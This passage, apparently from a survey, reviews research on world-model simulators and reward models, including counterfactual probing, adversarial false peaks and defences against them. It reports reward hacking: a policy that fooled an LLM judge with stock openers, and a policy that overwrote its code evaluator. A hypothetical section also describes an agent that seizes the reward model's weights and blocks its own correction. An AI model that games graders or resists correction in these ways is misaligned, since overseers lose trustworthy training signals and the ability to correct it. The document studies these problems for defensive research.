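More encouragingly, *PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between success rates in a world model and on a real robot, across a varied set of policies. The world model had learned from a robot's autonomous play instead of only from successful demonstrations. In *GroundedDream* (2026), however, two other world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. Training a policy to succeed in one particular simulator is a harder test than either comparison, because training rewards the policy for exploiting the simulator's errors.

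### Shorter simulations and discounted rewards

One defence is to simulate fewer steps from real starting points. Jiang and colleagues started some simulations just before the robot tends to fail, so that errors had less time to build up. This raised average success from 79.7% to 82.5% on two sets of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation. But short simulations are not always necessary. Kieto got good results with 1,400 steps by using real games to correct both the simulator and the policy, and notes that comparable methods usually simulate 15 to 20.

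Another defence is to reduce the reward when the simulation looks unreliable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a network to predict how far a generated clip would differ from the real recording. It returns a score H between 0 and 1, and the policy receives

(1 − αH) · R

where R is the reward model's score and α sets the strength of the penalty. On LIBERO, average success rose from 48.7% before this training to 63.7%. The best comparison method, a version of WoVR without updates to its world model, reached 60.9%. On a real humanoid, success rose from 27 of 40 trials to 32 of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

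A penalty of α = 0.3 worked best on two sets of tasks, while a third, with worse hallucinations, needed α = 1. A penalty that strong can go wrong in Shooter. Even if the reward model had learned to give the malformed explosion 20, α = 1 with H = 1 would reduce the score to 0, the same mistake the perfect reward makes. With α = 0.3, the score would be 14, still more than the 10 points for an ordinary hit.

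### Filtering out impossible simulations

A filter discards suspect simulations completely. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a strict threshold wastes useful experience, while a loose one lets in states the simulator cannot predict. *WorldPhy* (2026) trains a model to check generated robot videos for six kinds of physical problem. The researchers noticed that the model tended to overlook subtle violations, so they weighted errors on violations more heavily in training.

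Even a perfect check of the video's physics would miss some errors. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested six world models trained on expert demonstrations. When the actions differed from the experts', the error in the gripper's path grew by 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres, and the share of visibly broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Some videos looked plausible but showed a different movement from the one the robot had been told to make. A filter can detect this error only if it is given the actions as well as the video.

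In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a reward model on real robot runs that people had marked as successes or failures, then trained the policy only on simulated runs that the reward model classified as successful. They also retrained the world model on the real runs, including the failures. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy, and 11.6 of those points came from the simulated data. Because the filter selects runs by outcome, it would keep a simulated success that followed from an impossible step unless the reward model detected that step.

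### Training the reward and the simulator together

*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward model into the video generator. A small network uses the generator's internal representation to predict whether the robot has succeeded, and both parts learn from recorded successes and near misses. This is close to Talvitie's method because the reward predictor learns from the generator's representations and from real outcomes, but it does not learn from long simulations that have already drifted from reality.

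On eight tasks, the predicted rewards matched the real outcomes in 87.25% of runs. Judging success from the final generated frames was about as accurate, at 88.5%, so these figures don't show that the built-in reward was better than looking at the video. After two rounds of training the policy and updating the world model with the policy's new runs, success rates on two real tasks rose by 36.7 and 26.6 percentage points.

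Several projects improved the simulator with data from the policy they were training. Jiang and colleagues compared two world models trained on 2,500 runs each. Policies succeeded 77.5% of the time when trained in the model whose runs all came from the original policy, and 82.5% when trained in the model that included 1,000 runs from the improved policy. Amigo and colleagues ran their exploiting policies on the real robot and added the recordings to the training data. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5, and the final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 real trials. They trained a new reward model after each round, which is sensible if scores do not carry over between simulators, but they did not test whether the old reward model would have failed.

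Repairing the simulator alone can greatly improve a policy's success rate. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) compares policies trained in a robot world model before and after a repair. Each policy ran for 200 real trials, with an operator who did not know which one was running. Success rose from 46.0% to 76.5% after the repair.

Kieto combined several remedies. Halving the reward for experience points and making other changes to the reward raised real wins from 5.7% to 33.7%. Continually retraining the simulator on the policy's latest games raised them to 53.0%, and removing the death penalty and keeping the policy close to the version with the best real results raised them to 70.2%. All these wins were on the stronger side of the map, where the opponent wins every game against itself. In a separate test that held the rest of the training fixed, the repaired simulator added 9.2 percentage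 points. The halved reward corrected for one simulator's errors, and Kieto kept it while the simulator changed. If the repaired simulator no longer inflates the reward for experience, the policy now receives too little.

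## What can hand-made impossible inputs reveal about a reward model?

Simulators produce impossible inputs by accident, but researchers also make them on purpose to find out what a reward model has learned. In *counterfactual probing*, they change one feature of an ordinary input, hold the rest fixed and compare the scores. For example, they could take the corridor's step into the goal and change its landing cell from 4 to 1. This would show whether the reward model scores states and actions or only the cell entered, which no possible step can show.

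### A grid with no goal

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined a reward model for a small grid world, drawn as an 11-by-11 greyscale image. At the start of each episode, a goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The researchers used regression to train a network to predict the true reward from the images before and after each step of an expert's play. In this world, the network's predictions closely matched the true rewards.

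The true reward depends on whether the agent in the second image covers the goal block shown in the first. A map of the pixels that most affected the network's score suggested that it used mainly the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had found a shortcut. The block is hidden when the agent covers it, so the network could be right every time by giving 0 if a goal is visible in the second image and 1 if not.

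Ordinary play could not test this guess because the world always contains exactly one goal and the agent can hide it only by standing on it. So the researchers drew three transitions by hand.

| Hand-made transition | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| The grid has no goal | 0 | close to 1 |
| The grid has two goals and the agent reaches one | 1 | close to 0 |
| The grid has many goals and the agent reaches one | 1 | well below 0 |

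The first two results fit the guess. The third goes beyond it, because a network that only checked whether a goal was visible would have output 0. This network had learned to penalise visible goals instead of rewarding the agent for reaching one.

Michaud and colleagues then built a world with a goal in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Both numbers were wrong, but reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else the agent could do. Policies trained in this world on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

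The shortcut would fail in a world with an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. The learned reward would be close to 1 once the grid was empty, so the agent would head for the object and get a true return of 0. The researchers only imagined this world, but the prediction follows directly from the first probe.

The probes revealed the network's rule, but someone still had to work out where the rule would cause bad behaviour. The size of an error is a poor guide to that, for the same reason that subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to measure how far apart they are.

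An experiment by Michaud and colleagues with the video game Seaquest shows the same problem. The reward network relied heavily on the on-screen score, and its output became much noisier when the researchers removed that score from the screen. A policy trained on the noisy reward still earned 540 points, 58% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned under the same conditions. With the on-screen score present, a policy trained on the learned reward earned 712 points, 41% of what one trained on the true reward earned.

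### Counterfactuals the agent could have reached

In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) avoid impossible inputs. They note that editing single states can create situations that no sequence of actions could produce, and can miss behaviour that takes several steps. Their method starts from a state in a recorded run, picks different actions and lets the environment determine what happens next. The user sees the recorded run and the alternative, each with its average reward. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, the user might guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

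Most alternative runs would teach the user little, so an algorithm searches for informative ones. It favours pairs of short runs that behave similarly but differ greatly in reward. It also favours starting points where the policy strongly prefers some actions, alternatives that the reward function scores highly, and pairs unlike those the user has already seen. The best version, adapted from a search method used in game-playing programs, took about 15 seconds per pair.

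Wehner and colleagues tested the method on one learned reward function, in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. They used a neural network in place of a human user, trained it on 800 pairs described by 46 hand-picked features, and had it predict the rewards of new runs. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, though this was far better than when it was trained on randomly generated pairs. The experiment does not show how much a person would learn from the pairs.

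Guaranteeing feasibility also limits what the method can find. In the one-goal grid, the learned reward was correct for essentially everything an agent could do, so it would have looked sound on every pair of feasible runs. A user would have needed the empty grid, or a world with the goal-removing object, to discover the shortcut.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A language model can give almost any string as an answer, but no sensible policy would give most of them, and ordinary tests leave those out. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested every one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The tokens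 included word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

The models disagreed sharply, even when they came from the same developer. One developer's Gemma-based model gave its top scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", while its Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violent crimes. The Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code, but its second-lowest score went to "homosexuals".

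Christian and colleagues also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both, which is reasonable for a fragment of code, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. A model's scores for "worst" are therefore not its scores for "best" reversed, so the second question adds information.

The wording of the question also changed which words the scores separated most. On the question about the best thing, scores differed more between mildly positive and very positive words than among negative words. Nine of the ten models showed this pattern. On the question about the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal individually. The researchers suggest that asking human raters only which answer is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less able to distinguish between bad answers.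 They did not test this by training models on both kinds of question.

More common words also tended to score higher. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the pattern still held in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from a website where volunteers say which of two things they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users about more than 7,000 things. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.29 between people and models and 0.55 between pairs of models. People ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average.

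This comparison has weaknesses. The volunteers do not represent the public, and they saw pictures and chose between two items instead of judging answers to a question. A model might also give "Black people" a low score because the phrase is a strange answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?". However, a search for two- and three-token answers in one model found strings containing "Jews" among the lowest-scoring for both "greatest" and "worst". Most people would want the low score for "worst", but low scores for both suggest that the model penalises the word itself, whatever the question. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness causes this, because such words often appear in rejected answers.

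There is much less evidence about longer answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows over 16 billion two-token answers, so the researchers searched automatically for high-scoring and low-scoring answers instead of testing them all. In the one model they searched, code fragments again scored badly, and answers stressing that the question is subjective scored well. They did not formally test the framing effects or the agreement with human rankings on longer answers.

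### Where the scores come from

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) repeated the one-word test on the ten models with 54 versions of the question. They used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into "agency" (such as "success" and "freedom") and "communion" (such as "love" and "family"). For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The ten top tokens of the Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. Those of the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

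The underlying language models showed the same difference before they were trained as reward models. The researchers then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but then persisted. They needed roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce it substantially. Another team's models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

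These results trace a reward model's inductive bias to what the language model learned before preference training. Ordinary preference data probably contain little evidence about whether "freedom" is a better one-word answer than "love", so the scores depend heavily on that earlier learning. Christian and colleagues regard the earlier search as preliminary evidence that such findings extend to longer answers.

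### Rewriting an answer to change one thing

For answers of realistic length, researchers usually want to know how a feature such as tone or length affects the score. Comparing long answers with short ones is unreliable, because the long ones may also be more accurate. Researchers can instead have a language model rewrite each answer to change only that feature, but *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that language models change other things too. GPT-4o, for instance, corrected spelling mistakes even when told to change nothing else.

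Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. In one example, the researchers asked whether starting with a vowel affects the score of a film review that began with "It" and was full of typos.

- The original, with typos, scored −7.6.
- The first rewrite, which began with "Great", scored −5.6.
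- The second rewrite, which began with "It" again, also scored −5.6.

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, 0, because both are spelled correctly. Reber and colleagues repeated this on many reviews, adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

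The correction provably works under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the change. If it fixes spelling when lengthening an answer but not when shortening one, the side effects no longer cancel out. Second, the side effects must add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. This fails if, for example, the reward model penalises typos more heavily in formal answers than in casual ones.

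On several leading reward models, double rewriting gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported bias towards long answers may come from the way people measured it. But Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models.

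*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness to answers. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged across features, reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, which people also liked.

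Having people judge the same pairs makes imperfect rewriting less of a problem. If adding jargon also made an answer colder, the people saw the colder answer too, so their disagreement with the reward model is real, though jargon may not be the cause.

More recent work automates the choice of what to change. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), one language model proposes features that a reward model might wrongly favour, others edit answers to add or remove them, and another judges which version is better. The final checks use rewriting models from three companies, whose edits are less likely to share the same side effects. Using this method, the researchers found that a leading reward model often gives higher scores to answers with extra spaces between words. The results also led them to test invented details in answers about made-up events.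 These details raised the score by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93% predicted chance that a person would prefer the answer containing them, but the judge model preferred that answer only 16% of the time.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed explanation twice. Adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring answer must raise that answer's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer must lower its score. A rewriter that improves everything it edits would pass the first test but fail the second. After the researchers trained models to propose explanations that pass, only 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both tests. Some of the rest were presumably wrong, while others may have failed because the rewriting changed something else in the answer.

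The explanations that pass can help repair a reward model. He et al. added superficial features, such as padding and a more confident tone, to answers that people had rejected, then trained three reward models to keep preferring the other answer. On a test of resistance to such tricks, two of the models' scores rose from 70.2% to 77.8% and 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised them only to 74.8% and 76.2%. The third model, which started at 76.9%, gained about one point, little more than it gained from ordinary data.

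### Does "everything else the same" make sense?

Better rewriting cannot help if no answer could differ in only the chosen feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable and trains its reward model on approximations. Reber and colleagues define the ideal as changing one feature while holding every other property of the answer fixed. The 2025 paper holds fixed only the outside circumstances that produced the answer, so the changed feature may affect other features. For example, adding detail would normally make an answer longer. Only the 2025 paper's definition allows that extra length, so the two definitions can give different effects for the same feature.

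The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection in her 2019 article *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*. According to a common definition, an employer discriminates if it would have treated the same applicant differently had only the applicant's race been different. This assumes that race can change while the rest of a person's life stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race consists largely of social meanings and relationships, including how other people treat someone. If we hold those fixed, little of what we mean by race is left to change. And deciding which to hold fixed already requires a theory of what race is and why discrimination is wrong.

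Defenders of experiments on discrimination reply that the experiments change only what a decision-maker sees. In a typical study, researchers send employers identical CVs under names that suggest different races. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued in defense of this approach in 2011 that perceived race can have a well-defined effect even if nobody can change race itself. But a name may also suggest a social class or a generation, so the researchers still have to decide what the difference between two names represents.

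A reward model is a simpler case than an employer because it receives only the text. If replacing one name with another lowers the score by 0.3, that is a fact about the function, even if the new text describes a person who could not exist. Similarly, Michaud and colleagues say their drawings "may not naturally occur" but can still test a hypothesis about the function. The empty grid showed that the network gives a high score when no goal is visible, whether or not such a grid could occur.

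This reply settles what score the model gives, but not what score it should give. Suppose an answer correctly says that sickle-cell disease is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans. Swapping only the two groups makes the sentence false, so its score should fall. A rule requiring the same score for both versions would count a correct reward model as biased. This problem did not arise in the gridworld, where the true reward came from a program that could score any drawing.

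The reply also doesn't justify describing the cause of a change in everyday terms. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a reviewer says they kindly gave a film 2 instead of 1 because it was the worst film. GPT-4o made the review positive by changing "worst" to "best", so the reviewer now kindly gives the best film a very low rating. If the score falls, the reward model may be penalising this contradiction instead of the positive tone. Rewriting twice would not correct this, because the second rewrite restores "worst" and removes the contradiction. So the side effect depends on the direction of the change, which breaks the method's first assumption.

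Researchers could check for this by writing a third version that praises the film and gives it a high rating. If that version scores well, the contradiction is the more likely cause of the fall. The third version changes two features instead of one, but someone might write such a review.

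## Do adversarial inputs matter if no policy would produce them?

An adversarial input is one that a person or a search program has picked because a model gets it wrong. With reward models, the main concern is a *false peak*, an input that scores very highly although people would judge it bad. A false peak causes harm only if something leads a policy to it. Christian and colleagues found odd scores in their one-word test because they tried every token in the vocabulary, which no policy does in ordinary use.

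### Why a false peak might be harmless

In the closed corridor, R₂'s falsely high reward of 50 for the impossible jump is harmless. A language model can produce almost any string, but an answer with a probability of one in 10^250 adds almost nothing to a policy's expected score, even if it scores a million.

Training also learns only from answers that the policy writes. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates an advantage for each:

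A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. An answer that never appears in a group gets no advantage, so its score has no effect.

The penalty for moving away from the starting policy gives some further protection. Suppose the policy switches to giving one answer y every time. The switch pays only if

r(y) − (average score of the starting policy) > β · log(1 / π₀(y))

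where π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of writing y and β is the weight of the penalty. Take β = 0.01 and a string of 2,048 tokens, each of which the starting policy would pick with probability 1 in 128,000. The string would have to score 241 points more than the policy's usual answers.

The same formula gives almost no protection against short, easy answers. If the starting policy writes a stock phrase and then stops once in a million answers, the penalty for switching to that phrase is only 0.14 points. A policy that solves half its problems, at 1 point each, would raise its average reward by 0.5 points by switching to a phrase that always earns the point.

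### How optimisation can reach it

A reward model's training data cover a tiny part of the inputs it can score. Many functions that fit those data have their highest value outside them, because most inputs are outside them. Training also changes which answers the policy writes, so an answer's initial rarity is a poor predictor of how often it will appear later. If one answer in a group of eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is 2.65 and the others' is −0.38, so training strongly reinforces that answer even though it appeared only once.

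*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring, mostly for tasks with a known right answer. It describes experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. One error rewarded wrong answers that used the word "python", and the policy ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% without the error. Another rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", and the policy stalled at 64.3%. A third worked only half the time, and the policy never exploited it. The damage depended on how often the starting policy produced the trigger, multiplied by how much the trigger improved the score.

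Errors that a policy cannot trigger do much less damage. In another experiment in the survey, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final accuracy on a mathematics test only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Faulty tests for programming problems inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on new problems, and the policy did not exploit them more over 800 steps. So the first argument holds for some false peaks. But applying it to a peak requires evidence that training will not reach that peak, and showing that the input is rare at the start is not enough.

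### What a planning agent would need

The danger is greater for an agent that can plan. Suppose human feedback is perfect but expensive, so developers train a reward model on it alongside the agent. When the agent does something new and gets too high a score, people can judge the new behaviour and correct the reward model. But an agent that understands the world well could plan how to reach an input that the reward model scores too high, without trying any of the steps first. It might get hold of the reward model's weights, calculate which input scores highest, and look for actions that produce it. If the first attempt does irreversible damage, the correction comes too late. The agent might also foresee the correction and prevent it, because the current reward model would give a lower score to a future in which the reward model had been corrected.

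Access to the weights matters less here than it seems. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found extreme false peaks using only the scores, which a policy in training already learns from. After training, an agent normally receives no scores, so it would need a way to query the reward model or a copy of it. Practising on a different reward model might not help much. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked three leading reward models and found that attacks on one worked weakly or not at all on the others.

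Some policies have exploited direct access without elaborate planning. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. Its early attempts to do so failed and it went back to ordinary solutions, but it later succeeded. By the end, 99.9% of its answers were hacks, and it solved 1.2% of the problems. In a similar experiment, only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. These policies learned by trial and error, so the results do not show that a model could find a peak by calculation and reach it on the first attempt.

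The argument also depends on the agent trying to maximise the reward model's score. Training might instead produce an agent with habits that happened to score well, and it would then have no reason to look for a peak it had never encountered. Finally, some action has to lead to the peak. An agent could hold a printed picture up to its camera, but it could not make the jump in the closed corridor.

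### A policy that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a policy reaching an input that looked safe to ignore. The policy was being trained on questions with known answers, with a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and labelled the response correct or incorrect. During one run, the policy stopped solving problems and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It wrote only stock openers, such as a phrase announcing that a solution would follow, and the judge kept accepting them. According to Gupta and Joshi, a single opener eventually made up 94.26% of the outputs.

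An evaluation on serious attempts would not have revealed this, since the same judge was 94.3% accurate on VerifyBench, a benchmark of human-checked judgements. Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten content-free responses, including openers and bare punctuation, to questions from five datasets. The false-positive rate is the share of these responses that a judge accepted, and it should be zero.

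| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
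| Master-RM (7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of these errors. Larger judges were not reliably safer either, since the 32B and 72B Qwen2.5 models had higher false positive rates than the 7B and 14B models. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote lowered the 72B model's average false positive rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%.

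The last two rows show the models before and after the fix. Multi-sub RM is Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 judged answers. To make Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 negative examples, each containing only the first sentence of a model's solution and labeled "incorrect". They made sure none matched the ten test responses. The average rate fell from 1.1% to 0.1%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. Most of the improvement over the untrained 7B model came from the original 160,000 examples, which had already lowered the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%.

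Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge only on fixed responses and did not train a new policy against it. Gupta and Joshi later tested a repair during policy training. Against the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers. Training the judge further on the triggers they had found prevented all eight collapses across two datasets and cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. But a new search still found triggers that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

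The proprietary judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently. The closest newer results in the October 2026 survey are for open models. When researchers appended realistic triggers to responses, false-positive rates were 27.5% to 58% for Llama-based judges and at most 23% for Qwen- and Gemma-based ones.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

A language model might easily write an opener, but Zhang and colleagues found much stranger strings, made up of long runs of repeated code terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages. They put a fixed scrambling step between a policy and the reward model, so that the policy's sentences reached the reward model as nonsense, and then trained the policy on the resulting scores. One target was a Llama-based reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test. GPT-5's answers averaged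 17.5 on this model, while gibberish from the more successful of two versions of the method averaged 43.8. All 800 gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

These peaks are rare. Random strings averaged −3.4, and the scrambled text averaged −18.2 before training. The other version's responses scored about 7 when cut to 1,792 tokens and above 30 at their full length of 2,048. A policy that gradually lengthened such a response would get little extra reward until near the end.

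Zhang and colleagues used a scrambling step that an ordinary policy doesn't have, and they turned off the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The gibberish beat GPT-5's answers by about 26 points, far less than the 241 that a random string of that length would need to offset the penalty in the earlier example. Repetitive text is more probable than random text, so its penalty would be smaller, but the experiment doesn't show that normal training would find these strings. They are strong evidence that the reward model is wrong about gibberish, but only weak evidence that a policy will exploit the error.

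Resistance to artificial attacks is not strong evidence of safety either. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model that withstood attacks guided by its gradients, but a policy learned to exploit it in training.

### Training on failures a policy could write

Bukharin and colleagues searched for false peaks by training a policy to write responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. In a blind comparison, people agreed that the high-scoring response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases for the three targets. Ordinary training produced such failures in only 18% to 24% of cases when it continued for three times the best number of steps. So the search found many failures that ordinary training would have reached more slowly, or perhaps never.

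The failures were mostly readable, though not always fluent. One reward model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, another overrated text without punctuation, and the third overrated long answers that contained a patch of gibberish. The method can find a failure only if the second reward model does not share it.

The researchers then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and repeated the process once. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional one. In a simulated version, where a larger reward model replaced human judgement, the best score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that scores started to fall later. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the final policy worse, possibly because the examples were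 too alike. The whole process took three times as much computing as normal training.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, put more emphasis on fluency. Their method, REFORM, writes a response one token at a time, choosing only from a policy's most likely next tokens. To find a good response that scores too low, it uses a policy trained to give good answers and favours tokens that lower the score. To find a bad response that scores too high, it uses a policy trained on flipped preferences and favours tokens that raise the score. The researchers generated variants for 5% of the training pairs, kept those that the reward model ranked wrongly, and trained a new reward model on the enlarged dataset.

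The new model coped better on average with padding, repetition and misspelling, and slightly worse with capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each test used 512 pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be chance. Policies trained with the new model gave slightly less harmful answers and remained about as readable. But Pathmanathan and Huang stopped one of the main training runs early to get the best policy, so that run can't show whether REFORM, like Bukharin and colleagues' method, delays a collapse.

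*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) combined several kinds of altered text, some readable and some not. An AI judge preferred the resulting policy to one trained on an ordinary reward model in about 46% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary one in 39% to 43%; the rest were ties. This gain is modest but statistically significant. The new policy had also moved less from its starting point. These three projects used different models and measured different outcomes, so their results do not show which method is best. Only Bukharin and colleagues measured how long a policy could train before it got worse, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained a reward model on their gibberish.

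### Does training on unrealistic inputs help?

Unrealistic inputs are often much faster to generate, so it would be useful if training on them also protected a model against realistic ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tests this on classifiers in three domains. The paper defines an input as realistic if it corresponds to something that could exist, such as a grammatical sentence or a working program. In its experiments, realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as unrealistic ones.

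- **Text:** Unrealistic training helped partly. The unrealistic attack corrupted letters within words, and the realistic one swapped words for synonyms. On film reviews, accuracy against synonym swaps was 5.5% without special training, 9.3% after training on corrupted letters and 17.7% after training on synonym swaps. Generating four times as many corrupted examples did not close the gap.
- **Botnet traffic:** Unrealistic training worked completely. The task was to detect network traffic from hijacked computers. The unrealistic examples broke basic arithmetic, for instance when the total number of bytes did not equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Training on them still raised accuracy against realistic attacks to 100% on all three datasets, the same as realistic training. Without it, accuracy was 0%, 71% and 85%.
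- **Malware:** Unrealistic training gave little or no protection against realistic changes to malicious Windows programs.

The botnet result shows that training on impossible inputs can be useful. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that such an input helps if it moves the original example in a similar direction to a realistic attack, and about as far. In the malware case, the unrealistic changes went in different directions and were much smaller. But this explanation doesn't show why the protection was weaker for text than for botnets. The directions matched about equally well in both domains, and the sizes matched better for text. Coverage may explain more, because the synonym swaps were spread over a wider range of the text classifier's internal representations than the corrupted words were. All these comparisons require realistic examples, so developers would still have to make some.

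Tamber and colleagues come closest to repeating the test on reward models. They edited rejected answers, making up to 512 edits, until the answers outscored the preferred ones. The most natural edits replaced words with ones that a language model rated as plausible in context. The table shows how many of these edits an attack needed after different kinds of training, with failed attacks counted as 512.

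| Training for the reward model | Average edits needed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 48.6 | 99.3% |
| Paraphrases | 61.3 | 98.7% |
| Changes to the numbers that represent each token | 65.8 | 98.0% |
| Simple character and word errors | 71.4 | 96.0% |
| Token swaps chosen using the model's gradients | 76.2 | 97.0% |
| Combined methods, including inserted sentences | 83.1 | 97.0% |

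The third row is the least realistic, because the altered numbers generally correspond to no token. Training on them made natural attacks about a third longer, and training on gradient-chosen swaps made them more than 50% longer, but nearly all the attacks still succeeded. The protection also depended on the type of attack. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score in 2.33% of cases without special training, 1.99% after training on altered numbers, and only 0.03% after training on inserted sentences.

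These results resemble the partial benefit that Dyrmishi and colleagues found for text, but Tamber and colleagues did not train a reward model on the natural word swaps, so it is unclear how much more protection realistic examples would have given. Hundreds of edits can also turn natural text into something no policy would write. A closer replication would train one reward model on unreadable strings and another on the same number of readable failures, then train a policy with each and compare how long the two policies keep improving.

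## Can an explanation be trusted if it rests on inputs or activations that never occur?

Michaud and colleagues drew their impossible grids by hand, so they knew what they were testing. Many explanation methods generate impossible cases automatically, and the user never sees them. For example, a method might attribute two points of an answer's score to its length, even though that figure depends on the model's scores for hundreds of texts or internal states that never occur.

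### Dividing a score among features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a model, the features of an input take the place of the players and the score takes the place of the winnings. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected score, and averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1/M!) · Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)]

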